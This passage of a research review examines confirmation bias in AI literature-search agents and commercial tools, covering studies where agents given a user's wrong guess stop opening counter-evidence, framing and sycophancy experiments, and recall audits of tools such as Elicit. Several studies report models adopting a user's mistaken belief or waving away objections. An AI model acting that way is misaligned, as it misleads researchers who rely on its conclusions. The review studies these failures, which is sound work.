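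Searching for a guessed name is a natural way to check the guess, but a keyword search favours documents that contain the name. Xiao and Yu point out that their design cannot distinguish whether Luna preferred the user's answer or only repeated the user's words. The distinction matters for literature tools. An embedding search might return documents about both candidates for the same query, because they share a topic, and repeating the user's words would then do less harm than it did here.

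Qwen3-Next missed counter-evidence mainly because it did not open what it retrieved. With the wrong guess, it retrieved counter-evidence in 66 per cent of runs, compared with 75.5 per cent without the guess, but opened it in only 25.5 per cent, compared with 58 per cent. In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) found that models often leave pages unopened on the real web too. They collected 225 facts that had changed after the models' training ended, such as who runs a company. Luna answered 53.6 per cent of prompts without opening a page when it used its own web search, but only 9.9 per cent when it was given a fixed list of results. How much an agent reads therefore depends on the search system as well as the model.

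Across the seven model set-ups that worked from the fixed lists, answers from snippets alone were out of date 6.4 per cent of the time, against 1.3 per cent for answers that cited an opened page. Walters and colleagues also tested 50 claims about sport with the relevant page included in the prompt. Gemma-4-31b had endorsed the outdated claim 14 times when it had to find the page itself, but never did so when given the page. A smaller model, qwen3-8b, still made 8 errors with the page provided, down from 16.

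Haiku 4.5, GLM-5 and MiniMax failed mostly after opening the counter-evidence. With the wrong guess, MiniMax opened at least one document for the right answer in 68 per cent of runs, but still gave the wrong answer in 45 per cent of those, compared with 23 per cent without a guess. The same error rate rose from 1 to 25 per cent for GLM-5 and from 5 to 18 per cent for Haiku 4.5. Xiao and Yu put a model in this group when its accuracy fell but neither retrieval nor opening fell by as much as 20 points, so the models in it may have failed for different reasons.

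Walters and colleagues examined qwen3-8b for a possible cause of such failures, using methods that estimate which answer a model favours at each layer. When it named a player's old club despite having the current page, the new club was ahead in the upper layers until the old one overtook it in the last few. The page had influenced the model, but not enough to override what it already held. Agents that carry out whole research projects can fail in a similar way. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, a diagnostic evaluation from 2026, describes one that noted a plausible objection to its conclusion but dismissed it with arguments that did not address it.

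### Instructions to look for counter-evidence

In some runs, Xiao and Yu instructed the agent to search for evidence against the current leading hypothesis before answering. The table gives the change in percentage points relative to runs with the same wrong guess but no such instruction.

| Model | Counter-evidence retrieved | Counter-evidence opened | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +35.0 | +34.0 | +30.0 |
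| GPT-5.6 Sol | +39.5 | +39.5 | +40.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | +9.5 | +22.5 | +23.0 |
| GLM-5 | 0.0 | +1.5 | +30.1 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | +0.5 | +7.0 | −10.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0 | +0.5 | −1.0 |

The instruction changes what an agent looks for, which suits an agent that has been missing counter-evidence. Luna, Sol and Qwen3-Next recovered most of the accuracy they had lost because of the wrong guess. MiniMax had little to gain because it was already finding and opening the counter-evidence. If MiniMax judges conflicting documents badly, opening more of them could give it more chances to go wrong. The instruction is also risky for an agent that has already settled on the right answer, because the agent will then look for documents that support the wrong one.

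This explanation is an inference from the logs, and Xiao and Yu call these runs exploratory. GLM-5's results don't fully fit it. The model gained 30 points, more than it had lost from the wrong guess, but opened hardly any extra counter-evidence. The instruction probably changed how it weighed what it had read. A second instruction, to open at least one source for each candidate, raised Luna's accuracy by 16.5 points, barely changed Qwen3-Next's and lowered MiniMax's by 12.5.

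An alternative is to make the agent pursue several hypotheses separately. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Explore Before Committing*, looked for the earliest unrecoverable mistake in failed searches. About 78 per cent of failures on BrowseComp, a test that asks for hard-to-find facts, began with the agent exploring in the wrong direction, compared with about 6 per cent on GAIA, a broader test of AI assistants. Their system, HypoSearch, proposes up to five hypotheses, gives each its own limited search, and then compares the evidence. This keeps the first hypothesis from taking up the whole search.

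On a small version of BrowseComp, HypoSearch raised the accuracy of Qwen3.5-122B from 46.7 to 60.0 per cent. Most of the gain came from searching more than once, since running five ordinary searches and keeping the most confident answer reached 58.3 per cent. The percentages suggest a test of about 60 questions, so the remaining gap would be a single question. HypoSearch's clearest advantage is that it used fewer tool calls than five full searches. Both tests have one correct answer per question, whereas a literature review has to report how the evidence is divided.

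### Confirming and disconfirming tests

*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) turned Wason's number task into a game for language models. The model both guesses the rule and chooses the examples, whereas in Batista and Griffiths's chatbot experiment people guessed the rule and the chatbot supplied the examples. The model sees three numbers. Then, for up to 45 turns, it states the rule it suspects, proposes another triple and learns whether that triple fits the hidden rule.

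Jhaveri and colleagues measured confirmation bias as a ratio:

ratio = (tests that break the model's current guess) / (tests that fit it)

A model that only tried triples it expected to fit would score 0. Suppose it starts with −9, 55, −71 and guesses that all the numbers must be odd, while the hidden rule is that the middle number must be the largest. The triple 3, 9, 5 fits both rules, so the model learns nothing from the answer "yes". The triple 2, 9, 4 does not fit its guess but still gets "yes", so the guess is wrong.

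Jhaveri and colleagues tested eleven models, counting three Qwen models twice, with and without a reasoning mode in which they write out their reasoning first. Every ratio was below 1, from 0.14 to 0.72, so all the models mostly ran confirming tests. Models with higher ratios tended to find the rule more often, but switching on Qwen3-32B's reasoning mode raised its success from 33 to 41 per cent while its ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.14.

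The researchers then borrowed two prompts from experiments on people. In one, they asked the model to pick a property of its last triple and try the opposite. In the other, they asked it to find two rules at once, the hidden rule and its complement. With these prompts, average success rose from 42 to 56 per cent among the six set-ups that reason before answering. The other five averaged 19 per cent with or without the prompts.

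Training could make the habit last without a prompt. Jhaveri and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on its own transcripts from runs with the "opposites" prompt. When they told the trained model that its answers to hard competition problems were wrong and let it retry up to five times, it eventually solved 60 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for the untrained version. The larger Qwen3-32B showed no significant gain.

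The psychologists Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha argued in a 1987 paper, which Jhaveri and colleagues cite, that testing cases one expects to fit is not necessarily a sign of confirmation bias. Such a test can refute a guess if the true rule is narrower. In the example above, 3, 5, 7 fits the guess that all the numbers are odd, but the answer is "no" because the middle number is not the largest. Jhaveri and colleagues followed Wason in using mostly broad rules, which favour disconfirming tests.

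The objection also applies to literature search. Using the hypothesis as the query does harm only if the search tool cannot return evidence against it, such as a study that found no delay. The keyword search in Xiao and Yu's worlds seldom returned such evidence when the agent's query named the wrong candidate.

### When only the wording changes

The wording of a question can affect the conclusion drawn from the same papers. In *This Treatment Works, Right?*, Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the abstracts of clinical trials from Cochrane reviews and asked them paired questions, such as how effective and how ineffective a treatment is. Another model then classified the direction of the evidence described in each answer.

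When Yun and colleagues asked the same positive question twice, the two answers agreed on the direction of the evidence 76.2 per cent of the time. When they asked the positive and the negative question, the answers agreed 72.0 per cent of the time. This framing effect is statistically clear but small, at about four points, while repeating the same question changed the conclusion about a quarter of the time. The framing effect was larger in four-turn conversations in which the user also mentioned a friend's experience and online testimonials, with agreement falling from 78.4 to 70.7 per cent. It was no larger for questions in plain wording than for those in technical wording.

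Other 2026 studies report larger failures, but their measures need careful interpretation. In *Framing QA*, Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026) asked nine open models about the same legal, financial and medical cases in many ways, some naming the right answer and some a wrong one. They report that a model can have good average accuracy but almost no consistency, because a case counts as consistent only if the model gets every version right. Each yes-or-no case has at least 54 versions, so a model that got each one right 95 per cent of the time, with errors at random, would get all 54 right for only about 6 per cent of cases. Near-zero consistency can therefore occur without any framing effect.

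Adas, Tsvilodub and colleagues (2026), in *Confirming Our Biases?*, gave six models 160 prompts and found that answers shifted towards the user's framing even on factual topics. Half of the prompts told the model to support or challenge the user's belief, so part of that shift comes from the models following instructions.

Extra reasoning doesn't reliably help a model resist a user's wrong belief. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) added such a belief to questions that three models had already answered. When a model's first answer was uncertain, it was more likely to adopt the user's error with reasoning switched on. With reasoning on, Qwen adopted the error in 56.1 per cent of these cases and Doubao in 39.8 per cent. The models had no search tool, so the study tested how they weigh a claim but not how they find evidence.

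### When the evidence is incomplete

A model can also mistake missing evidence for counter-evidence. In *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?*, Ai, Wu and colleagues (2026) assembled 718 claims from expert-maintained databases, for example that one protein directly activates another. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 whether the literature supports or refutes each claim, and let it answer "uncertain".

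On 406 of the molecular biology claims, the model's verdict matched the database 60.3 per cent of the time when it read one abstract that experts had chosen as a reference, and 52.2 per cent when it read five abstracts from a single search. In both conditions it called too many claims refuted, because it treated a lack of support as a refutation. Confirmation bias would favour the claim under test, so it cannot explain this error. If the phone researcher's tool found five abstracts of studies that never measured how quickly teenagers fell asleep, a model could report that phones do not delay sleep.

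*Cherry-pick Override*, a 2026 paper, reports that language models acting as judges have a related tendency to under-use verdicts that take neither side, even when their instructions allow them.

Repeated searching reduced the problem. Ai and colleagues built an agent called ProClaim that stores each fact it finds, with its source and stance, outside the model's working text and reads that record before choosing the next query. ProClaim matched the database on 80 and 78 per cent of the claims in the two biology sets, and the general-purpose agent Codex matched it on 86 and 74 per cent. In these tests, an agent whose later queries depended on its earlier findings came closer to the experts' view than a model that searched once. The same kind of loop misled agents in Xiao and Yu's worlds, but the agents here had no wrong guess from a user and could search the open scientific literature.

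### Newer models

None of these search experiments included newer models such as Claude Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6.1 Sol. In the nearest test, *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) asked 106 models yes-or-no questions about personal decisions such as a cat's name. When the user said that one name was better and added "right?", Sonnet 5.5 agreed 39 percentage points less often than when asked a neutral question, and GPT-6.1 Sol 28 points less often. Several older models agreed more often.

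The resistance depended on the wording. In 103 of the 106 models, ending the sentence with "maybe?" drew more agreement than ending it with "right?", by 27 points on average. Agreement also rose in 105 models when the user said they had already settled on the name and then asked whether it was the better choice. The user in Xiao and Yu's worlds stated a belief and then admitted being unsure, which resembles the wordings that newer models still tend to go along with. Parikh's questions had no correct answer and gave the models nothing to search, so they cannot show whether a newer agent would look for the counter-evidence.

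## Audits of retrieval models and literature tools

Xiao and Yu's fictional worlds show how an agent can lose counter-evidence, but most researchers use commercial tools on real questions. An audit tests such a tool against a published review. The auditor gives the tool the review's question, then calculates the tool's recall and precision by comparing the studies it returns with those the review included.

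Recall and precision both depend on the quality of the list of studies they are measured against. In *AutoSynthesis* (2026), an AI agent that carries out whole meta-analyses included five of the seven studies in a human-made one, plus three others. One of these came out after the human team's search had ended, and another was a preprint on a site the team had not searched. Of the two missing studies, the agent failed to find one and could not obtain the full text of the other. Allowing for the later study, the preprint and the unavailable text raises recall from 71 to 86 per cent and precision from 63 to 88 per cent.

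Human searches also miss studies. In *BibliZap*, an evaluation of a tool that follows citations, researchers re-ran the queries that 66 systematic reviews had used in PubMed, the main free index of biomedical papers. On average the queries found 75 per cent of the studies in the finished reviews, so the review teams probably found many of the others in different databases or in reference lists. A tool with a recall of 75 per cent has therefore matched one careful database query, but not the full search behind a review.

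### Elicit against four published reviews

Elicit is a commercial research assistant that takes a question in ordinary language, finds papers and screens them with a language model. Lau and Golder (2025), in *Comparison of Elicit AI and Traditional Literature Searching in Evidence Syntheses*, tested its review mode in February and March 2025 using four reviews. Two were Cochrane systematic reviews, one on a class of drugs in fertility treatment and one on breast reconstruction. The other two were an umbrella review (a review of reviews) on the harms of vaping and a scoping review (which maps a literature) on the cost-effectiveness of programmes to increase physical activity.

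For each review, Elicit selected the 500 papers it ranked most relevant to the question and drafted screening criteria. Lau and Golder edited the criteria to match the original review, and Elicit scored every paper against them. They then asked the original authors about papers that only Elicit had found. Eleven met the criteria, so Lau and Golder counted them in the reference lists.

Elicit's recall averaged 39.5 per cent (range 25.5 to 69.2), compared with 94.5 per cent for the original searches. Its precision was 41.8 per cent, compared with 7.55 per cent. However, the precision comparison is biased in Elicit's favour, because its figure was calculated after screening and the figure for the original searches before screening. Lau and Golder's counts allow Elicit's search and screening to be assessed separately.

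| Review | Studies on the reference list | In Elicit's top 500 | Left after Elicit's screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaping harms | 58 | 27 | 16 |
| Physical activity | 51 | 24 | 13 |
| Fertility treatment | 52 | 40 | 36 |
| Breast reconstruction | 45 | 24 | 16 |

Before screening, about 6 per cent of the papers Elicit retrieved belonged on the lists, close to the human figure, and average recall was 56 per cent. Elicit missed 91 studies because they were not in its top 500 and another 34 because it rejected them.

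Of the 91, 76 were in Semantic Scholar, the database that Elicit searches. Most of the loss therefore came from Elicit ranking other papers higher and from the top-k cut-off, even with k at 500. All 21 breast reconstruction studies that never reached the top 500 were in the database.

Elicit's screening was strict and inconsistent. It rejected some vaping reviews over "uncertainty regarding specific age range", much as the language models in the thoracic surgery study rejected doubtful papers. But it accepted nine pre-2015 papers on physical activity that the criteria excluded. It also scored two copies of one paper differently, accepting one and rejecting the other.

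### Elicit's claim of 95 per cent recall

In May 2026, Elicit announced that its search had reached 95 per cent recall. According to its product page, a single search by meaning finds 95 per cent of the included studies across 888 Cochrane reviews. *Evaluating AI-Assisted Systematic Literature Review*, a conference abstract by Tang, Cappelleri and colleagues at Pfizer and Elicit, describes the method. They used each review's title as the query and counted how many of its included studies the search returned, leaving out any study without a DOI, the permanent identifier that publishers give to articles.

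Elicit's figure covers only the search, so it should be compared with Lau and Golder's 56 per cent, not the 39.5 per cent. Elicit has also changed since early 2025 and can now gather up to 40,000 papers for one review. A longer list of results raises recall, but Tang and colleagues report neither the length of their lists nor the precision of the search. The DOI rule probably removes some of the studies that are hardest to find, such as old or unpublished trials.

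The test's queries are Cochrane titles, such as "Vasodilators for women undergoing fertility treatment", which are compact descriptions written by people who know the subject well. The researcher with the question about phones starts without such a title. The test therefore shows how well the search works when experts have already framed the question, and the figure could be much lower for a poorly framed one.

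Tang and colleagues also report that abstract screening kept 96.9 per cent of relevant papers and full-text screening kept 99.5 per cent. If the three stages lost papers independently, about 92 per cent of relevant papers would survive all three. That would be a very large improvement on 2025, but the company's own staff took part in the tests, and each stage was measured on a different sample.

### Other tools and research agents

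Results for other tools vary widely. *Artificial Intelligence and the Literature Search* (Adam, 2026) presents figures from a continually updated review for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality. Across 18 studies of 22 search tools, median recall was 17 per cent, ranging from 0 to 97, and median precision was 7 per cent. A 2025 systematic review found three studies in which generative AI did the searching. The tools missed 68 to 96 per cent of the relevant studies, with a median of 91 per cent.

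Some of this variation comes from how a system breaks down the question. *Chained Prompting for Better Systematic Review Search Strategies* (2026) tested conventional search strategies that a language model wrote for 81 reviews from descriptions of the patients, treatment, comparison and outcome. With the dataset's descriptions, average recall was 62 per cent, and 18 strategies found none of the target studies. With descriptions from the researchers' prompt, recall rose to 87 per cent, and only three strategies found none. Someone who had run only one of the 18 failed searches might have concluded that no relevant studies existed.

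An independent test of current tools in cardiology found that wording had less effect. In *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools*, Di Febo, Jeanneret Medina and colleagues (2026) put questions about a heart-failure treatment to ChatGPT-5, PubMed and the literature tools Elicit, Consensus and Scite. They used free versions and took the top ten results. Three specialists then rated every paper without knowing which tool had found it.

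ChatGPT-5 did best, with a median of 90 per cent of its results rated relevant, and Scite did worst, with 20 per cent. The choice among four wordings, such as "How effective is" and "What is the clinical benefit of", had no significant effect on the share of relevant results. This counts somewhat against the query link, but the wordings differed little in slant, and the share could stay the same even if the papers changed.

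In the same test, the median paper that PubMed returned had 31 citations, against 45 for Scite, 97 for Elicit, 102 for Consensus and 130 for ChatGPT-5. Publication dates were similar for PubMed, Elicit, Consensus and ChatGPT-5, so age probably doesn't explain the difference between them. The AI tools other than Scite thus favoured well-known work, which is one of the three kinds of narrowing. Whether this removes dissent depends on how obscure a field's dissenting papers are.

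Di Febo and colleagues also pooled the 59 studies included in four human reviews, one for each topic. Twenty-six of them did not appear in any tool's results. This comparison is harsh because a top-ten list isn't meant to be complete, but many users of a free tool read only that list.

Deep-research agents, which search repeatedly and write a report, also omit much of what experts cite. In *TaxoBench* (2026), the best of seven agents found 20.9 per cent of the papers that experts had cited. The best of three newer agents, tested later, found 25.1 per cent, mainly because the newer agents listed more papers. Experts choose citations partly by taste, so an agent could miss many of them and still cover the main findings. Meta-analyses have stricter rules about what to include, so their reference lists make a fairer test.

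Xie, Su and colleagues (2026), in *MetaSyn*, built a test from 86 meta-analyses in Nature Portfolio journals. The systems searched a shared collection of 140,585 PubMed records and wrote a report on each question. Xie and colleagues compared each report's included studies and the direction of its conclusion (positive, negative or mixed) with those in the published article.

| System | Reference studies retrieved | Reference studies listed in the report | Same direction of conclusion |
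|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, one search | 91.7% | 51.2% | 51.2% |
| GLM-5.1, one search | 91.7% | 51.0% | 51.2% |
| GPT-5.4, one search | 91.7% | 48.4% | 55.8% |
| GPT-5.4 with a separate screening step | 79.3% | 39.3% | 59.3% |
| GPT-Researcher, an agent using GPT-5.4 | 72.3% | 30.3% | 52.3% |

The first three systems retrieved nearly all the studies but left almost half out of their reports. In a further test, Xie and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 only the correct studies, and its reports still listed only 48.0 per cent of them. A better search engine would not fix this problem. It resembles the failures of agents that had the counter-evidence in the invented worlds but did not use it.

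Reports that listed more of the right studies did not reach the published conclusion more often. The system with the separate screening step listed 39.3 per cent of the right studies and matched the direction of more conclusions than any other in the table, though its eight-point lead over the lowest-scoring system amounts to only seven reviews. Recall is evidently a weak guide to whether a conclusion is right, at least at these levels. The direction score records only a match or a mismatch, so it cannot show whether the wrong conclusions leaned towards "positive".

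### Recall of supporting and contradicting papers

Measuring recall by stance requires a reference list that records whether each paper supports or contradicts a claim. SciFact-Open, a benchmark for checking scientific claims, provides one. In *Large Knowledge Model*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) used its 279 claims to compare the retriever released with the benchmark against their own system, LKM, which breaks papers into claims and the reasoning behind them. Each system returned 50 papers per claim. The reference list held 1,125 supporting or contradicting claim-paper pairs. This table gives the counts implied by the published recall figures.

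| | Supporting pairs | Contradicting pairs | Contradicting share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference list | 690 | 435 | 39% |
| Found by the released retriever | 237 (34.4%) | 206 (47.4%) | 47% |
| Found by LKM | 523 (75.8%) | 295 (67.8%) | 36% |

The released retriever found contradicting papers more readily than supporting ones, the opposite of what would happen if ranking by similarity hid refutations. LKM found supporting papers more readily. But contradicting papers made up nearly the same share of its results as of the reference list, and it found 89 more of them than the older system, so a reader of either list would see plenty of disagreement.

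The result fits the four-paper example, where the refutation in the searcher's own vocabulary came first every time. Claims in SciFact-Open are specific statements, so papers that support or refute a claim probably share most of its terms. The benchmark is weaker evidence about a paper like P4, which contradicts the claim in another field's vocabulary.

The reference list may also have affected the difference between the two sides. Huang and colleagues started with 460 pairs labelled by people and added pairs that the two systems had found and two AI models agreed on. One model's confidence threshold was 0.90 for adding a contradicting paper and 0.80 for a supporting one. The higher threshold could have excluded refutations that only LKM had found, which would make the older retriever's recall of refutations look better than it was. The list also omits papers that neither system found.

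A ranker that barely distinguishes a claim from its denial would show a researcher both sides when she types her hypothesis. But if she then searched for the opposite claim, she would get much the same list, and if most papers reported one result, most of that list would too. A ranker that handled negation better would make the second search more useful, but it could also make the first list more one-sided by leaving out papers that refute her hypothesis.

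Tools that check papers with a language model after the search already respond to such differences. WisPaper's deep search makes a checklist for each question and ranks papers by how much of it they satisfy. In examples from Ju and colleagues, a query about long-term marijuana use and the brain produces the neutral criterion that a paper "investigates the effects". A query for a guideline recommending a certain drug produces the criterion that the guideline recommends or includes it, which is what that user wants. But if the phone researcher asked for papers showing that phones delay sleep, a checklist built the same way could mark down every study that found no delay.

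Summaries can also misrepresent the stance of the studies they cover. Booth, in *A Discussion of Agentic Tools for Literature Identification*, gives an example from Consensus, which displays a meter of how far studies agree on a question. Six studies were marked "yes" and seven were marked "possibly", "mixed" or "no", but the tool's conclusion was positive. Booth also objects that the tool reports findings without weighing study design, so a case report can count as much as a randomised trial.

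### Equal recall and different answers

Most of these audits count how many studies a tool misses but do not compare the results of the missed studies with those of the studies it finds. Lau and Golder leave it to future research to determine whether Elicit favours certain types of study.

Suppose a review of phones and sleep includes ten studies of how many minutes later teenagers fall asleep after using a phone in bed. Six come from media researchers and report delays of 15, 17, 20, 20, 23 and 25 minutes. Four come from insomnia clinics and report −3, −1, 1 and 3 minutes. Each study has a standard error of 5 minutes, so the pooled effect is the plain average of the ten results, 12 minutes.

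| | Studies found | Recall | Pooled effect (95% interval) | Average of the missed studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool X | 15, 17, 20, 23, 25 | 50% | 20 minutes (15.6 to 24.4) | 4 minutes |
| Tool Y | 15, 20, 25, −1, 1 | 50% | 12 minutes (7.6 to 16.4) | 12 minutes |

An ordinary audit would give both tools the same score. With Tool X's biased selection, though, the researcher would report a delay of 20 minutes, and her interval would exclude the answer from the full set. Her five studies also agree as closely as expected from their standard errors, so the usual statistical check for inconsistent results would find nothing wrong. The same check on Tool Y's studies would show strong disagreement.

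When all studies have equal weight, the error in the pooled effect is

error = (1 − recall) × (average of found studies − average of missed studies)

For Tool X this is 0.5 × (20 − 4), or 8 minutes. The shift shrinks as recall rises. At the 39.5 per cent recall that Lau and Golder measured, the estimate would shift by about 60 per cent of any difference between found and missed studies. At 95 per cent recall, it would shift by only a twentieth of that difference, so even a 16-minute difference would move it by less than one minute. If Elicit's claim holds for ordinary questions, the search itself can do little harm to a meta-analysis, whatever its biases.

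An auditor could make this comparison without running further searches, because a meta-analysis reports the result of each included study. Norman and colleagues came close to doing so when they simulated screening for reviews of diagnostic tests and found that screening in ranked order gave no more error than screening in random order. But they used a fixed pool of papers, so the test would have to be repeated on tools whose searches aren't limited in this way.

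### Profiles, hidden steps and repeated use

Auditors generally ask a tool each question once. Di Febo and colleagues opened a new conversation for each prompt and made sure that ChatGPT's memory was inactive. Starting fresh makes the comparison between tools fair, but it also removes any feedback from earlier searches.

WisPaper builds a profile of each user between searches from saved papers, likes, dislikes and declared interests. Each saved paper adds its title, abstract, keywords, journal and authors. The folder's name adds a label, so a folder called "phone harms" would add the researcher's hypothesis to her profile. Ju and colleagues give "vision-language models from Google/DeepMind" as an example of a starting interest, which would restrict the daily feed by institution as well as topic. They tested the search, which found 22.3 per cent of the expert-cited papers in TaxoBench, and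 how well the model turns questions into criteria and checks papers against them. They did not test what the feed leaves out after months of use.

Users cannot easily check this. For *FootprintRAG*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight researchers, from doctoral students to early-career scientists, about searching the literature with language models. The researchers said that tools often rewrite a query without showing the user, who then can't tell whether the tool tried reasonable directions or narrowed the search too soon. They also thought that top-k cut-offs could hide useful papers, especially on interdisciplinary subjects or where authors use varied terms. These are opinions from a small group, but the 76 studies that Elicit could have returned and didn't are a measured case of the same problem.

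The interviewees preferred a short list of papers worth a second look, such as ones from sources underrepresented in the current selection, to seeing everything a tool had discarded. Liu and colleagues built a system that offers such a list before it writes a summary and lets the user add or remove evidence.

Checking one tool's results with a second may add less than it seems to. Booth points out that Elicit, Consensus and Undermind all rely heavily on Semantic Scholar, and asks how much independent searching a user gets from running all three. In the cardiology test, the five tools returned 670 results in total, but only 316 different papers after removing duplicates within each topic.

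*BibliZap* comes closest to testing how relevance feedback steers an open search, and its results favour feedback. Its citation tool starts from relevant papers that reviewers kept from a PubMed search and follows citations from them through several levels. Adding the tool's top 500 results to the PubMed search raised average recall from 75 to 91 per cent by finding studies that the original query had missed. The median number of records to screen rose from 1,889 to 2,388.

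Recall was 75 per cent when screeners stopped the PubMed search at the first relevant paper and relied on citations from there, and 90 per cent when they stopped after three relevant papers. A "more like this" search may not perform as well, because citations can link papers that use different words, and a ranker working from text similarity may miss those links. The searches that began from three papers also required reading a median of 7,198 records.

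## Changes in what scientists read and cite

An audit shows what a tool returns for one question. If researchers rely on tools that narrow the evidence, what they read and cite should also change. Scientists debated a similar change in the 2000s, when journals were moving online.

### Online journals and narrower citation

In 2008, the sociologist James Evans reported that as more journal issues came online, scholars cited fewer distinct articles, more recent ones, and a smaller group of journals. *Research Publications Online* (2008), a news release from the US National Science Foundation, which supported the work, describes how he used a database of over 34 million articles to compare the online availability of journals from 1998 to 2005 with citations from 1945 to 2005. Writing in The Scholarly Kitchen (2008), the publishing consultant Phil Davis put the effect at 14 per cent fewer distinct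 articles cited for each year of a journal available online. The total number of citations did not fall.

Evans's explanation resembles a feedback loop. Online, people search rather than browse as they would in a library. Results are sorted by date and relevance, and some search engines also rank articles higher if earlier users chose them. Readers then follow links between articles, so each scholar who picks an article makes it easier for others to find. Davis attributed the change to these tools rather than to online access itself. He also doubted that the change was bad, since a field that agrees sooner on which papers are important may be working more efficiently.

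Larivière, Gingras and Archambault (2008), in *The decline in the concentration of citations, 1900–2007*, reached the opposite conclusion. They counted the citations that more than 27 million papers had received, and measured concentration in three ways:

- **Papers cited at least once.** Of the papers published in 2005, 80 per cent in medicine, 60 per cent in the natural sciences and engineering, and 55 per cent in the social sciences had a citation within two years. In the early 1970s the figure was about half.
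- **Papers needed to reach 80 per cent of all citations.** Between 1990 and 2005 this share rose from 24 to 33 per cent of papers in medicine, from 23 to 28 per cent in the natural sciences and engineering, and from 19 to 28 per cent in the social sciences. A higher share means that citations are more spread out.
- **The Herfindahl–Hirschman index.** This is the sum of the squares of each paper's share of the citations. It fell for most of the century.

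The index was the only measure of concentration that Evans used, according to Larivière and colleagues, but it is a poor guide when a field is growing. If 100 papers share the citations equally, the index is 100 × 0.01², or 0.01. If the field then grows to 200 papers and half of them receive 80 per cent of the citations, the index falls to 0.0068, although citations are now less equal. The share of papers needed to reach 80 per cent of citations falls from 80 to 50 per cent, which correctly indicates greater concentration, so that share is better evidence that citations spread out after 1990.

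The two results can both be true, because other changes could have spread citations faster than online searching concentrated them. Larivière and colleagues did not analyse online availability. They argued that Evans's effect must be marginal or an artefact, because most journals were online by then and citations were still spreading out. Kozlowski, Andersen and Larivière (2023), in *Uncited articles and their effect on the concentration of citations*, found that concentration was still falling, mainly because fewer articles went uncited. They traced this to the growing weight of Asia and Europe in science. The overall trend may depend more on who publishes than on how people search.

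### A belief built by selective citation

Evans and Larivière's team counted citations without examining what the cited papers had found. Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, examined the findings behind a single claim about inclusion body myositis, a disease that destroys muscle. Many papers stated that patients' muscle fibres produce β amyloid, a protein known from Alzheimer's disease, and that it damages the fibres. Greenberg, a neurologist, collected all 242 English-language papers in PubMed that addressed this claim, along with the 675 citations they used to support their statements.

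Ten of the papers mattered most because they reported experimental data on the claim. Four, all from one laboratory, supported it, and the other six weakened or refuted it. In three of those six, independent laboratories examined 35 patients and found no affected muscle fibres in 28 of them. The four supportive papers received 94 per cent of the 214 citations to the ten. Authors left out the contrary data rather than criticising them.

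The group behind the four supportive papers had also written two of the neglected ones, so loyalty to a laboratory doesn't explain this pattern. The group never cited one of those two contrary papers, although it cited other experimental papers on β amyloid 104 times.

Review articles amplified the imbalance. Greenberg traced chains of citations between papers and found that 95 per cent ran through four reviews by the same group, none of which contained new data on the claim. Between 1996 and 2007, supportive citations grew sevenfold to 636, while critical citations reached only 21. Three papers also misreported a study, saying it had "confirmed" the claim when it had found no β amyloid in three of its five patients and only a few affected fibres in the other two.

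Greenberg then simulated a network in which every supportive statement also cited the contrary papers available at the time. Five of the six neglected papers became authorities, as measured by the kind of calculation search engines use to rank web pages. The original imbalance therefore came from authors' choices about what to cite, without any AI tool.

Greenberg studied one belief in a small specialty and did most of the coding, with a colleague checking 17 per cent of the papers. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer*, a review of surgery to remove tumours that have spread to the lungs, describes a similar case in a network built from 51 follow-up studies and the colorectal cancer papers they cited. A paper that questioned the operation received only two citations there.

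Such citation histories affect what tools find when they follow citations. In the *BibliZap* evaluation, citation searching recovered many studies that a database query had missed. But a tool that followed reference lists backwards from the reviews on β amyloid would mostly have found the four supportive papers. It could still have found the contrary papers by comparing texts or, if they cited the supportive work, by searching for papers that cite it.

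### Papers that use AI as a research method

*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu, Evans and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of AI and the breadth of science. It covers 41.3 million papers published between 1980 and 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. It excludes computer science and mathematics, where researchers develop AI methods instead of applying them.

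To find papers that used AI, the researchers trained two versions of BERT, an early language model, one on titles and one on abstracts, and averaged their outputs. They took their training examples of AI papers from AI journals and conferences. Twelve experts then labelled a sample of papers without seeing the model's classifications, with three experts labelling each paper. Against these labels, the model's F1-score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.875 out of 1. The model identified 310,957 papers as using AI, or 0.75 per cent of the total.

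Hao and colleagues measured breadth with a quantity they call knowledge extent. An embedding model turns each paper's title and abstract into 768 numbers, p. For a batch of n papers,

c = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

knowledge extent = the largest distance from any p to c

Researchers drew 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 other papers from a discipline, compared how far each batch extended in embedding space, and repeated this 1,000 times. The median extent of the AI papers was 4.63 per cent smaller. The article's abstract describes this as a smaller "volume of scientific topics", but the measure is a distance, so the result does not mean that AI papers covered 4.63 per cent fewer topics. The measure also depends on the single most unusual paper in each batch. A separate measure of how evenly papers spread across the space also showed a contraction, and the contraction appeared in more than 70 per cent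 of over 200 subfields. Some of it might come from shared wording, because papers that describe neural networks will have somewhat similar embeddings whatever they study.

The second main result concerns papers that cite the same earlier work. If n papers cite it, and k citations run between those papers, then

engagement = 2k / (n × (n − 1))

If ten papers cite the same study, there are 45 possible citation links between them. If nine of those links exist, engagement is 20 per cent. Engagement was 22 per cent lower when the cited study used AI, which would leave about seven links in this example. This might mean that researchers who build on the same AI-assisted study don't know of each other's work.

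Hao and colleagues found further signs of this among 590 million pairs of papers that cite the same work. The closest pairs that did not cite each other were 76.5 per cent closer in the embedding space than the closest pairs that did. Some of that difference is expected, because there were ten times as many pairs without a citation between them, and a larger group will usually contain a closer pair. However, papers that cite an AI paper covered a space 3.46 per cent wider than papers that cite a non-AI one.

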